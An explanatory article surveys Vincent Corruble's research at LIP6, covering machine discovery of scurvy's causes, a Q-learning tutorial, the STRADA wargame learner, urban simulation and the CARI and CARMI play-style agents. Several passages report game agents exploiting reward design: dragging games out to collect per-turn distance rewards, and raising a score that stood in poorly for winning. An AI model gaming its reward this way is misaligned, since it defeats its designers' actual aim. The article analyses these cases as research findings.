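# Vincent Corruble's research on reinforcement learning and autonomous agents at LIP6

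## Corruble's career, doctoral students and research methods

Vincent Corruble is an associate professor of artificial intelligence at Sorbonne Université in Paris and a member of the multi-agent systems group at LIP6, the university's computer science laboratory. Most of his research is on agents, programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions, and in particular on multi-agent systems, in which several agents share an environment and each chooses its own actions. With doctoral students and collaborators, he has built agents that learn to command an army in a wargame, agents that populate a simulated city, and agents that play a video game the way different human players do. Since about 2019 he has also worked on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm.

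Corruble trained as an engineer at École Centrale de Lille, then took a master's degree in systems engineering at the University of Virginia and a doctorate in AI at Université Pierre et Marie Curie, now Sorbonne Université. According to *Vincent Corruble*, a speaker biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, he held postdoctoral posts in South Africa, the United States and the United Kingdom before joining LIP6, and has belonged to its multi-agent group since 2007. In the list of his publications on the French open archive HAL, *Vincent Corruble*, his first paper on wargames is from 2000. Later papers cover teams of patrolling agents, games that adjust their difficulty to the player and, from around 2011, city simulation. The list has nothing from 2015 to 2019, and its papers from the 2020s study human play-styles. His entry on the bibliography site csauthors.net,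 also titled *Vincent Corruble*, has the same gap but adds a 2024 paper on testing safeguards for language models, the separate systems that check a model's inputs or outputs for harm or failure.

### Machine discovery in the history of medicine

In the 1990s Corruble worked on machine discovery, a branch of AI that uses programs to make scientific discoveries or to reconstruct how people made them. One of his reconstructions concerned scurvy. Sailors knew as early as the fifteenth century that fresh fruit and vegetables mattered, yet physicians proposed dozens of other causes and did not accept diet as the only cause until the early twentieth century. They lacked the concept of a vitamin, which explains why nobody could say how fresh food worked, but not why they failed to settle on the rule that people without fresh food fall ill. In *Discovery of the Causes of Scurvy*, Corruble and Ganascia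 (1993) looked for the reason by giving the old evidence to a program.

The evidence was 25 cases of scurvy or recovery from it, dated between 1602 and 1810, which they took from a French medical dictionary of 1880. They described each case with up to ten features, such as temperature, humidity, hygiene, the variety of the diet, the presence of fresh food, and the severity of the disease on a scale from 0 to 5. Their program, CHARADE, first adds to each case any facts that follow from its description. For example, if hygiene was "average" at best, it was also "good" at best. The program then searches for IF-THEN rules and keeps only those that no case contradicts. A rule covers a case when the case meets all of the rule's conditions. CHARADE keeps looking for rules about a case even after one rule explains it, so it can find competing explanations.

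In the first run, the program had no medical theory and produced 12 rules. Two used only fresh food: severity was at least 2 without it (5 cases) and at most 2 with it (13 cases). Together they covered 18 of the 25 cases, which made fresh food the leading factor. The other rules used the variety or quantity of food, hygiene or temperature, and each matched an explanation in the medical literature. No rule used humidity, though the naval physician James Lind had considered damp air the main predisposing cause.

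Corruble and Ganascia suspected that physicians of Lind's generation got the idea that humidity mattered from medical theory rather than from the evidence. These physicians believed that the body's fluids tend to become corrupt and that perspiration carries the corruption away. They also believed that damp air blocks the pores and that the acidity of fruit cleans the fluids. Corruble and Ganascia wrote this theory as a handful of axioms with two new concepts, the level of perspiration and the quality of the fluids. They left out the claim that corrupt fluids cause scurvy, but CHARADE found that link in its second run. Healthy fluids went with a severity of at most 2 (14 cases), and corrupt fluids with a severity of at least 2 (9 cases). The false theory now covered 23 cases, compared with 18 for the true one.

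Corruble and Ganascia read the wider coverage as greater explanatory power, and suggested that it helps to explain why humidity remained an accepted cause for so long. The appendix to their paper, which prints all 25 cases, suggests a simpler reason for the difference. Only 18 cases record whether the patients had fresh food, and the fresh-food rules cover all of them. At least five of the 23 cases covered with the old theory must therefore lack this information, and in those the axioms infer the state of the fluids from other features, such as poor hygiene at sea. The old theory thus covered more cases by filling gaps in the record, but it did not fit the recorded facts any better, since CHARADE rejects any rule that has an exception. The experiment shows how such a bias could have misled physicians, but not how far it did, because there were so few cases and the researchers had to translate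 them into the program's vocabulary themselves.

Corruble and Ganascia (1996) obtained a similar pair of results for a second disease, leprosy. In *The Discovery of the Causes of Leprosy*, they reproduced both steps towards the right explanation and, after adding older medical beliefs, the false reasoning of earlier centuries. Corruble and Ganascia (1997) gave a fuller account of the scurvy work in *Induction and the discovery of the causes of scurvy*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, and stressed that a scientist's social and cultural surroundings influence what he or she infers. This research did not involve agents or rewards, but it dealt with a difficulty that recurs throughout the later work, which is that a learning program's conclusions depend heavily on the terms used to describe the world to it.

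### Reinforcement learning

CHARADE learned from a fixed set of cases, whereas a reinforcement learning agent produces its own cases as it learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. At each step the agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens into a numerical reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and learning means improving the policy.

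Take a scout in a very small wargame. There are two states, Camp and Ford, and two actions, wait and advance. Advancing from Camp brings the scout to Ford and costs 1 point, a reward of −1. Advancing from Ford captures a town, which earns 10 points and ends the game. Waiting earns nothing and changes nothing. For every pair of a state and an action the agent stores an estimate of the total reward that will follow, and all four estimates start at 0. Q-learning, a standard method, corrects the relevant estimate after each move:

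new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

The learning rate α, here 0.5, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The discount γ, here 0.9, makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. The part in brackets is the error, the difference between the value implied by the latest experience and the previous estimate.

Suppose the scout advances twice in its first game and wins. The estimate for advancing from Camp becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = −0.5. The estimate for advancing from Ford becomes 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5, with no next state to add because the game is over. Although the scout won, its estimate for advancing from Camp (−0.5) is now lower than its estimate for waiting there (0). If it always took the action with the highest estimate, it would stay in Camp forever. Learning agents therefore make some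 choices at random to explore.

If the scout advances again in a second game, the estimate for Camp becomes −0.5 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.5) = 1.5. The estimate now includes some of the value of the town, because the move from Camp made its capture possible.

| Estimate | After game 1 | After game 2 | After many games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance from Camp | −0.5 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Wait in Camp | 0 | 0 | 7.2 |
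| Advance from Ford | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Wait at Ford | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The values in the last column hold if the agent keeps trying every action. Its final policy is to advance in both states. Waiting still has a high value because the scout can advance one step later for a discounted reward.

A table like this works only while the state space, the set of all situations the agent can face, is small. Even noughts and crosses has up to 9! = 362,880 orders of play, a bound that Airiau uses in the lecture slides *Introduction apprentissage par renforcement* to show how quickly games outgrow a complete search. Many of those orders lead to the same position, which reduces the number of entries needed, but a wargame with dozens of units is far beyond any table. One remedy is abstraction, which replaces a detailed description of states or actions with a coarser one that the agent can learn from. If ten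 units each have a strength from 0 to 100, there are 101 to the power 10 combinations, more than 10 to the power 20. If the description distinguishes only "strong" from "weak", there are 1,024. However, the agent can then no longer tell a unit at 55 from a unit at 95, and it cannot learn to do so through practice, even if the difference decides battles.

### What changes with several agents

Adding agents increases the number of possible joint actions as well as the number of states. In the usual formal description, which Airiau gives in *Normal Form games*, the set of joint actions is the product of the players' separate action sets. If U units have A actions each, there are A to the power U joint actions, so ten units with four actions each have 4 to the power 10, or 1,048,576, in every state. A central learner with a separate estimate for each joint action would hardly ever try the same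 one twice.

Letting each unit learn separately cuts this to 10 × 4 = 40 estimates per state, but it makes the environment unstable. Suppose one scout can cross a river to win a town worth 10, but only while a second scout holds the bridge. If the second scout holds the bridge half the time, crossing is worth 5 on average to the first. Once the second scout learns to always hold it, crossing is worth 10, and the first scout's earlier experience is out of date even though the map and rules have not changed.

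The agents must also divide the credit for a shared result. A global reward credits every unit with the whole team's result. In the example, both scouts then receive 10 when the town falls, and the one on the bridge learns that holding it was worthwhile. But a third scout who was wandering in the woods at the time also receives 10, and its estimate for wandering rises just as much. A local reward credits each unit, or each group of units, only with its own result. The third scout is then no longer rewarded for wandering, but the scout on the bridge receives 0 for an action that was necessary for the victory. A third option is to give each unit the difference between the team's result and the result the team would have had without it, which is 10 for the scout on the bridge and 0 for the wanderer. This is the fairest of the three rewards and usually the hardest to compute, because it requires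 working out how the game would have gone without that unit.

### Doctoral theses

Much of the later research took place in doctoral projects. A French thesis has a director, who is formally responsible for it, and often one or more co-supervisors (*encadrants*), who guide the student's work. Corruble supervised the three doctorates below with Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, a professor at LIP6.

- **Cédric Herpson, 2012.** Herpson, who is now an associate professor in the same group, names El Fallah Seghrouchni and Corruble as his supervisors on his own page, *Cédric HERPSON*.
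- **Quentin Reynaud, defended 29 April 2014.** Reynaud (2014), in *A Hybrid and Flexible Agent Architecture for Urban Simulations*, designed agents that behave believably as residents of a simulated city. El Fallah Seghrouchni was the supervisor. Corruble was co-supervisor together with Jean-Yves Donnart of the technology and defence company Thales, the industrial link.
- **Pierre Le Pelletier de Woillemont, defended 11 September 2023.** The thesis, *Simulation Of Diverse Human Play-Styles In Video Games* (2023), used reinforcement learning to create agents that play as different kinds of people do, for the automated testing of games. Its author was an employee of the games company Ubisoft France and had begun the project on 1 June 2020. El Fallah Seghrouchni was the director and Corruble the *encadrant*.

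The Ubisoft project had started with a broader subject, developing video games with multi-agent reinforcement learning. The finished thesis was reviewed by Georgios Yannakakis of the University of Malta and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the safety research centre that Corruble had visited in 2019. He is a personal link between the games research and AI safety, but the thesis abstract is about game testing and does not mention safety.

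Two other researchers, Laurent Navarro and Charles Madeira, contributed to systems that Corruble helped to build. Both are documented as his co-authors, which does not establish that they were his doctoral students. *Dynamic Level of Detail for Large Scale Agent-Based Urban Simulations* (2011), by Navarro, Flacher and Corruble, proposed simulating large crowds by varying the detail of each agent. Navarro was then affiliated with both Thales and LIP6. Madeira wrote with Corruble on STRADA, the system that learned to play a commercial wargame.

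## Learning to command an army in a wargame

From 2004 to 2011, Corruble and Charles Madeira worked on a program that learns to command an army in Battleground, a commercial wargame published by Talonsoft that simulates Napoleonic battles. Two armies take turns on a map of hexagons, and a player can move every unit in a single turn. The game came with a scripted AI opponent whose rules the designers had written by hand. Such scripts are laborious to write and do not adapt, so a player who finds a weakness can exploit it in every game.

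*Bootstrapping the Learning Process for the Semi-automated Design* (Madeira, Corruble and colleagues, 2004) set out a plan for an opponent that would learn its strategy by playing. Madeira and Corruble later named the method STRADA. *Combining Reinforcement Learning with a Multi-Level Abstraction Method* (Madeira and Corruble, 2011) gives the most detailed account of the experiments.

Their test scenario, "Death in the Flèches", covers one stage of the battle of Borodino in 1812, in which Napoleon's army attacks Russian positions. The armies have 101 and 83 units on a map of 35 by 20 hexagons. Madeira and Corruble estimate that there are about 10^2000 possible states, and about 10^180 joint manoeuvres for one army and 10^150 for the other. The figure of 10^180 corresponds to roughly 60 possible moves for each of 101 units (60^101 ≈ 10^180). Backgammon, in which reinforcement learning had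 already had a famous success, has about 10^20 states and 100 actions.

### From hexagons to 33 orders

The first step was to divide decisions as an army does. Top leaders give orders only to subordinate leaders, who give orders to units, and reports on the situation travel back up. A top leader needs a wide view of the battlefield but little detail, so it can work with a much coarser description than a unit in combat needs.

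Madeira, Corruble and Ramalho (2005), in *Generating Adequate Representations for Learning from Interaction in Complex Multiagent Simulations*, introduced an algorithm that produces such descriptions for each level of command. It borrows from terrain analysis, the military practice of studying how ground affects an operation. In the 2011 version the algorithm works as follows:

1. **Find the key locations.** A set of rules picks out places that give an advantage to whoever holds them, such as bridges, road junctions, high ground and the scenario's objectives. On the Borodino map the rules found eight.
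2. **Divide the map into zones.** Each connected stretch of difficult terrain becomes a zone. The key locations then serve as seeds for further zones, which grow by absorbing neighbouring hexagons. Obstacles, slow terrain and changes of altitude hold back this growth, but each failed attempt to absorb a hexagon makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. Any hexagons left over form zones of their own.
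3. **Merge the small zones.** A zone that is very small compared with the map joins a larger neighbour. Six zones remained at Borodino.
4. **Build the states and actions.** The algorithm combines the zones with a list of variables to describe the state, and the key locations with a list of tasks to form the possible orders.

Battleground already had five types of order: extreme attack, regular attack, regular defence, extreme defence and wait. In an extreme attack the units pack together as tightly as the rules allow, and in an extreme defence they hold their ground until the whole formation is in disorder. The four attack and defence types each need one of eight locations, while waiting needs none, so a leader has 4 × 8 + 1 = 33 possible orders.

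The state has 32 variables. Eight describe the leader's own group: two coordinates for its centre, the strength of its infantry, cavalry and artillery, and its fatigue, quality and freedom of movement. The other 24 give the strength and fatigue of each side's troops in each of the six zones.

Madeira and Corruble estimated that this reduced the state space from 10^2000 to about 10^82. The figure is rough because the variables are continuous and the count depends on how finely they are divided. *Designing a Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive AI for Large-Scale Strategy Games* (Madeira, Corruble and Ramalho, 2006) gave the same 10^82 for an earlier description with 64 variables. The reduction in actions is easier to verify, because three leaders with 33 orders each have 33^3 = 35,937 joint orders, but each leader compares only its own 33.

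This simplification loses detail. A leader cannot distinguish two Russian brigades standing together from two at opposite ends of the same zone, and it cannot order an attack on any place that the rules did not select. The scripted AI had to handle everything at a finer level of detail.

### The learner and its scripted subordinates

Even 10^82 states are far too many for a table of estimates, so a small neural network calculates the estimates instead. It has 32 inputs, one for each state variable, 80 hidden units, and 33 outputs, each giving the estimate for one order, with about 5,200 connections in total (32 × 80 + 80 × 33). Because all situations share these connections, a correction made in one situation also changes the estimates in similar ones, which lets the learner generalize to some extent.

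The training algorithm, Sarsa(λ), is a relative of Q-learning named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, next state, next action. After each turn it corrects its estimates much as Q-learning does, but it uses the estimate for the order the leader actually gives next, even if that order is random, rather than the best estimate in the next state. In this experiment, leaders explored by giving a random order 1% of the time.

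The λ in Sarsa(λ) determines how far back a correction reaches. A column may need several turns to march to a village, and the reward comes only when the village falls, so Sarsa(λ) also corrects the estimates for earlier orders, by less for each turn further back. Madeira and Corruble set λ to 0.7. If one ignores the discount γ, an order given one turn earlier receives 70% of the correction, one given two turns earlier 49%, and one given five turns earlier about 17%.

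During training, the game's own scripted AI commanded the whole enemy army, which gave the learner an opponent for thousands of games without any human player. It also ran the lower ranks of the learner's army, carrying out the orders of the three leaders at the top. If these subordinates had been learning too, they would have executed even a sensible order to attack badly at first, and the value of that order would have kept changing as they learned. Scripted subordinates were competent from the first game and followed the same rules throughout, so only the top level had to learn.

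Madeira and colleagues called this bootstrapping, and intended the learner to take over more decisions step by step. The published Battleground results cover only the first step, in which the program learned to choose orders for three leaders while the script handled the movement and fighting of individual units.

### Global and local reward

The reward for each turn was the change in the game score during that turn. The score rises when an army captures objectives or inflicts losses, and falls when it loses objectives or suffers losses. These changes add up to the final score over a whole game, so a leader that maximises its total reward also maximises that score.

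That holds for the global reward but not for the local one, which counted only the points of a leader's own units. Madeira and Corruble tested both rewards, with and without communication. Leaders that communicated could see which orders the other two leaders had given on the previous turn, but had to learn from a larger state.

Each of the four combinations trained for up to 10,000 games, first with the French attacking and then with the Russians defending. Every point on the learning curves is an average over 50 evaluation games. For comparison, Madeira and Corruble also measured the scripted AI, a human player and leaders that gave random orders.

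| Reward | Communication | French attack | Russian defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | No | Level with the script | At least level with the script and the human |
| Global | Yes | Level with the script, with smoother progress | Far better than the script and the human |
| Local | No | Very poor | At least level with the script and the human |
| Local | Yes | Between random orders and the script | Far better than the script and the human |

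When attacking, leaders with a global reward matched the script's performance after a few thousand games. They learned to combine a frontal assault with a march along the edge of the forest, around the Russian position, to seize the most important objective. Leaders with a local reward did not learn to cooperate. One group retreated rather than help its partner, because fighting brought it heavy losses and it never captured an objective itself. Left alone, the partner had no chance against a strong, well-positioned enemy.

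A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even when every leader learns correctly. Group A can attack the Russian front and draw the Russians' fire while group B goes around the flank and takes a village. B is already in contact with the enemy, so it loses some men if it withdraws.

| Orders (invented example) | A's own points | B's own points | Army's total |
|---|---|---|---|
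| A advances, B advances | −20 | 60 | 40 |
| A retreats, B advances | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| A advances, B retreats | −40 | −20 | −60 |
| A retreats, B retreats | 0 | −20 | −20 |

With a local reward, A scores 0 if it retreats, but −20 if it advances with B and −40 if it advances alone, so it learns to retreat. B's best choice is then to fight on alone and lose 10 points rather than 20. The army ends up with −10, when it would have scored 40 if both had advanced. With a global reward, A compares these two totals and advances.

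The local rewards in the table add up to the global one, but A bears the loss from the attack while B receives the gain. Madeira and Corruble gave a similar historical explanation. Nineteenth-century offensives usually sacrificed many soldiers in headlong charges before fresh reserves overcame the defenders, and a local reward discourages that sacrifice. They did not connect the result with AI safety, where rewards that lead a system away from its designers' aim are also a concern.

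The local reward did no such harm in defence, probably because a group holding its own position both suffers the losses and keeps the points for the objective, so its interests differ less from the army's. Madeira and Corruble also noted that good defensive strategies are simpler because Battleground always gives the defender a favourable position and these armies move slowly. Communication had made little difference to the final level of performance in attack but clearly improved the defence, and they did not establish why.

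### How far the Battleground results go

The margin over the scripted AI varied a great deal between experiments. Madeira and colleagues reported in 2006, using larger armies of 128 and 102 units, that their French commanders far outperformed the script. They tested one network with 45 outputs against 45 separate networks with one output each, and both came close to the average score of a human player. Johnson and Reibman's popular summary, *Artificial intelligence can learn to play a complex war game*, gives scores of about 80 for the human and −380 for the script. In 2011 the best French commanders only matched the script. Both the armies and the abstraction had changed by then, so the results don't give a single measure of how much better the method was than the script.

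The comparison of rewards is based on one scenario. The network's inputs and outputs refer to particular zones and places on the Borodino map, so a new battlefield would need a new analysis and new training. People chose the tasks, the variables and the rules for finding key locations, which is why Madeira and Corruble described the method as semi-automatic.

A more serious problem is that the learner faced the same scripted opponent in training and evaluation. Madeira and colleagues had argued that an opponent can soon exploit any strategic weakness in a rule-based program, and their learner may have learned to do this over 10,000 games against one such program. The evaluations therefore measure how well it beat that script but give little evidence of how it would do against an opponent that played differently. In 2006 the researchers suggested self-play, or training the learner against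 itself, as a later improvement.

The comparison with human play was also limited. The human in the 2006 experiment was Madeira, whom the paper describes as an average player. Like the learner, he controlled only the top commanders and left the rest to the script. This made the conditions equal but prevented him from using any skill he had in moving individual units. A score close to his is therefore not evidence that the program could match experienced players of the full game.

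### From Battleground to real-time strategy

In *Extending the STRADA framework to design an AI for ORTS*, Navarro and Corruble (2009) tested the method's generality by applying it to ORTS, an open-source platform for research on real-time strategy games. Unlike Battleground, ORTS generates a new map for every game, hides areas that a player has not explored, and requires players to gather resources and build a base before they can raise an army.

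Because the maps were random, Navarro and Corruble could not fix key locations in advance. They used "dynamic tactical points" instead, which the program identifies during play wherever it finds a group of buildings. It describes each point by the strength of friendly and enemy forces there, their ratio, the level of risk and the available resources. Each feature has a few possible values, giving 36 kinds of point. This let a leader learn about attacking weakly defended bases in general, rather than one specific bridge or hill as in Battleground.

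They also divided the army into fighters, explorers, workers and manufacturers, each with its own orders and view of the game. The reward became a weighted mixture of the global score, a local reward for each leader, a reward for following a superior's orders, and a term for the interaction between the four branches.

The program trained for 5,000 games on a scenario from the 2007 ORTS competition, playing against that year's winner, RTSComp07. Its score began to rise only after more than 1,500 games. By the end, it scored 78% higher than a version that chose at random, and 45% below the estimated score of RTSComp07. The program had learned to explore and gather resources but built only a few offensive units. RTSComp07 attacked early in the game, before the program had completed the many steps needed to raise a large army.

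Navarro and Corruble then designed three easier training scenarios. In one the program explored an empty map, in another it commanded a ready-made force against a known enemy base, and in the third it built an army from a complete base. After training on these and playing another 2,000 games against RTSComp07, the program scored 235% above random and 16% below its opponent.

The program still won very few games. It now produced a large army, but it could not coordinate an attack on the enemy base or a defence of its own. The score came mainly from collecting resources and killing enemy units, so it could rise a long way without the program becoming more likely to win. The score had been the measure of success in Battleground, but in ORTS it was a poor substitute for winning at the level the program had reached.

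Learning agents have since beaten the best human players of several complex strategy games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network of 15 million parameters against itself in a real-time game with hidden information, with a reward only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. As an aid similar to Navarro and Corruble's training scenarios, they started the two sides close together and moved them apart as the agent improved. Researchers also continue to work on Battleground's genre, as in *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Palma, Santos and Dias, 2025), and on hierarchies of agents with separate roles, as in *STRATA* (2026).

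## Simulating people in cities and video games

Madeira and Navarro judged their wargame agents by the score. In other projects, Corruble and his students wanted agents that behave like people, whether or not that behavior is optimal. To measure the resemblance, they tried observers' ratings for the residents of a simulated city and gameplay statistics for video games.

### Residents of a simulated city

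Reynaud built his city residents from components he called high-level modules. The rest of the architecture treats each module as a black box, so a designer can add or replace one without knowing how the others work. Modules can favour different behaviours at the same time, and a composition mechanism combines their outputs into one decision.

One module gives residents anticipation, the ability to act on predictions about their near future. In *Evaluating the Believability of Virtual Agents with Anticipatory Abilities*, Reynaud, Donnart and Corruble (2014) tested whether observers notice the difference. In an online survey, 144 people compared two one-minute videos of a resident's morning around the Place de la République in Paris. The resident with anticipation left home early enough to reach work on time. It was only slightly hungry, but it stopped at a café on the way because it would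 have no chance to eat before noon. On a scale from 1 to 7, anticipation raised the average rating for efficiency from 3.69 to 4.64 and for believability from 4.44 to 4.96.

Reynaud and colleagues then compared the two kinds of rating and found that believability rose with perceived efficiency up to a score of 4, then levelled off. They suggested that it might fall for agents that seem too efficient, and called this pattern a "Canny Hill". The evidence for the hill is thin because the observers saw only two behaviours. The curve therefore largely compares people who gave the same video different marks, and is little evidence of how believable they would find a third, more efficient resident.

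Simulating residents in detail also takes a lot of computing time. Navarro and colleagues reduced it by merging nearby agents with the same short-term goal into a group that perceives and acts as one person. In a simulated underground station with at most 100 or 300 agents, this saved 43–69% of the computing time and changed the use of ticket machines and other objects by 3–11%. With 500 or 1,000 agents, the difference in object use grew to 14–36%. In the full simulation, queues blocked the way to the ticket barriers, and some agents became stressed and left. This crowding disappeared when agents were merged, because a group took up only as much room as one person.

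Two years later, in *A Flexible Approach to Multi-Level Agent-Based Simulation with the Mesoscopic Representation*, Navarro, Corruble and colleagues let grouped agents share their emotions, decisions and plans but keep separate bodies. Use of the objects in the station now matched the full simulation to within 3%, even in a crowd, but the saving fell to 2–14%. In a city of 10,000 agents who mostly walked around, the saving was 18–43%.

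### CARI: one agent for many play-styles

The Ubisoft project addressed game designers' need to know how hard a new level will be, which depends on how people play. A level may be easy for players who shoot from a distance and very hard for those who rush in with a knife. Human testers are scarce during production, and an agent that learns only to win tends to settle on one way of playing.

The usual way to produce different play-styles is to write a reward function for each style and train a separate agent with it. In *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input*, Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022) described a single agent, CARI, that can replace them all. They first presented it at a conference in 2021.

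They tested it in a turn-based shooting game of their own, in which three heroes fight five scripted enemies for at most ten turns. The reward function is a weighted sum:

R(r, s) = r₁θ₁(s) + r₂θ₂(s) + … + r₇θ₇(s)

Each θ stands for something that happens in the game, and each r is the coefficient that sets its value in points. The seven events are stabbing an enemy, shooting an enemy, hitting cover instead, blocking an attack with a shield, taking damage, the average distance between the heroes at the end of a turn, and winning. Training repeats the following loop:

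1. Draw each coefficient at random from its range, for example from −1 to 3 for a stab and from 0 to 20 for a win.
2. Add the seven coefficients to the description of the state that the agent receives.
3. Play one game with this reward function and improve the policy.

The second step is essential because, without it, the same stab in the same position could earn 3 points in one game and lose 1 point in the next, and the agent could not tell the two games apart. Including the coefficients in the state makes these two different states, so one policy can choose a different action in each. After training, a designer can change the play-style by changing the coefficients, with no further learning.

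For comparison, the researchers defined seven archetypes, or extreme play-styles, and trained a separate agent for each. This took 105 hours in total, or 15 hours per agent, compared with 15 hours for CARI. Each of these agents then played 500 random games, and CARI played 500 with each archetype's coefficients.

| Archetype | Defining statistic | Separate agent | CARI | Wins, separate agent | Wins, CARI |
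|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact (knife) | Stabs per game | 13.8 | 13.7 | 53% | 45% |
| Sniper (rifle) | Shots per game | 12.2 | 12.4 | 77% | 67% |
| Grouped | Distance between heroes | 3.0 | 4.8 | 44% | 72% |
| Scattered | Distance between heroes | 17.9 | 16.6 | 26% | 41% |
| Safe | Health lost by heroes | 63% | 50% | 61% | 88% |
| DPS (damage) | Health lost by enemies | 93% | 97% | 75% | 82% |
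| Win Only | Games won | 89% | 92% | 89% | 92% |

CARI won more often with five of the archetypes and less often with Contact and Sniper. Safe is the clearest improvement, since CARI protected its heroes better and won more. With Grouped and Scattered, part of the gain may have come from following the style less closely, since CARI kept its team less tightly together in the first case and less spread out in the second. Each agent was trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. A hand-written program for the Contact style, of a kind studios often use for testing, won only 21% of its games.

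Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues thought the separate Grouped and Scattered agents, which drew 38% and 48% of their games, did poorly because they dragged games out to collect the reward for distance at the end of every turn. This fits Scattered, whose coefficient for distance is +3.5. Grouped's coefficient is −3.5, so in the formula as written every extra turn reduces its reward. The explanation works for Grouped only if some further adjustment made small distances count as positive.

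CARI's main attraction is the range of styles it can produce between the archetypes. In 20,000 further games with random coefficients, its behaviour changed gradually with each coefficient, even somewhat beyond the ranges used in training. But the coefficients set what the agent should value, and a designer who wants to imitate a real player knows only what that player did. The method doesn't provide a way to derive coefficients from a player's actions, or ensure that human play-styles lie within CARI's range.

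### CARMI: statistics as a target

In *Automated Play-Testing Through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation*, Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022) dealt with both problems by giving the agent a target. CARMI (Configurable Agent with Relative Metrics as Input) receives a list of numbers, z, that sets how its statistics should compare with those of human players on the same level. CARMI needs only summary data from those players, such as the number of shots in a game. Studios often record such totals already, whereas storing every move is expensive.

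The researchers first convert each statistic to a relative scale by subtracting the players' average on that level and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how much players differ. A value of 0 is average, and 1 is one standard deviation above average. If d_t is the distance between the agent's relative statistics and z at step t, the reward is

r_t = d_(t−1) − d_t, with a further −d_T at the last step T.

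The agent gains points by moving closer to the target and loses them by moving away. Over a whole game, each intermediate distance is added once and subtracted once, which leaves the starting distance minus the final distance, d_0 − d_T. The final penalty subtracts d_T again, making the total d_0 − 2d_T. Since d_0 is fixed, the agent can increase the total only by finishing closer to the target.

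This example uses one statistic, shots per turn, on an invented level where players average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A target of z = 1 means 2.5 shots per turn. For simplicity, the table gives one reward per turn, although a turn in the real game has many steps.

| Turn | Shots fired | Shots per turn so far | Distance from target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 5 | – |
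| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (last) | 3 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |

The rewards add up to 5 − 2 × 0.5 = 4. If the game ended at a distance of 2, they would add up to only 5 − 2 × 2 = 1, whatever happened before the end.

Relative targets make the agent useful for testing. With z = −1.96, designers ask the agent to shoot as rarely as the 2.5% of players who shoot least, and its number of shots serves as a prediction of how often those players would shoot on a new level. If designers asked for exactly two shots, they would learn only that two shots are possible.

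The 2.5% figure depends on the players' statistics following a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. That is doubtful for rare actions such as using a shield, which players did about 0.1 times per turn in training. If the standard deviation were also 0.1, z = −1.96 would correspond to −0.096 shields per turn, which is impossible. The sample was also so small that 2.5% of its 25 players is less than one person, so the most extreme targets come from the assumed curve rather than from anyone's recorded play.

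### How well CARMI predicted new levels

Thirty people played ten levels of a richer version of the game, with up to seven enemies, new healing and "empowering" abilities, and 1,258 possible actions instead of 61. The researchers kept the data from 25 players and dropped the first level, which served as an introduction. They used the next seven levels for training, which gave 175 sets of statistics (one per player per level), and the last two for testing. CARMI trained for 24 hours on five statistics: shots, stabs, empowered shots, heals and shields per turn.

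To choose realistic targets, the researchers sorted the players' results into three clusters of similar play and drew values of z from each. The table shows the percentage of games won, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Cluster | Players, training levels | CARMI, training levels | Players, unseen levels | CARMI, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 ± 11 | 52 ± 5 | 100 ± 0 | 75 ± 13 |
| 2 | 95 ± 4 | 77 ± 3 | 100 ± 0 | 80 ± 8 |
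| 3 | 87 ± 10 | 67 ± 7 | 75 ± 25 | 52 ± 20 |
| All | 88 ± 4 | 68 ± 2 | 95 ± 8 | 74 ± 7 |

CARMI's win rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the players' on both sets of levels, but CARMI correctly predicted that the new levels would be easier overall. It also predicted that players would shoot and stab more often there, though it underestimated the increase in stabbing. Players went from 1.0 to 1.7 stabs per turn, and CARMI from 0.9 to 1.2.

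Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues emphasize the third cluster, in which both the players and CARMI did worse on the new levels. The intervals are too wide to support that emphasis. The players' win rate on those levels could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, which includes their 87% in training, so it is not clear that the new levels were harder for them.

The comparison with an agent trained only to win is no stronger. That agent won just 33% of its games, half as many as CARMI, whereas the Win Only agent in the CARI experiment won 89% in a simpler game. A reward given only for the final result is hard to learn from in a game with so many possible actions. The weaker agent may have predicted difficulty poorly because it was poorly trained, and a competent win-only agent might have done better.

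Averages can also match while the underlying games differ. A more demanding test compares the whole distribution of play, including which statistics occur together. The researchers used two measures, both 0 for identical distributions and higher the more the distributions differ.

| Difference from players | Win-only agent | CARI | CARMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler, training levels | 10.17 | 9.34 | 6.69 |
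| Kullback–Leibler, unseen levels | 9.53 | 9.38 | 9.74 |
| Jensen–Shannon, training levels | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Jensen–Shannon, unseen levels | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

CARMI was clearly the closest to the players on the training levels. On the unseen levels, it was the furthest from them by the first measure and narrowly the closest by the second. The claim that it generalizes therefore holds for several averages and for the direction in which difficulty changed, but not for the distribution of play-styles, which is also difficult to estimate from only 50 human games on the unseen levels.

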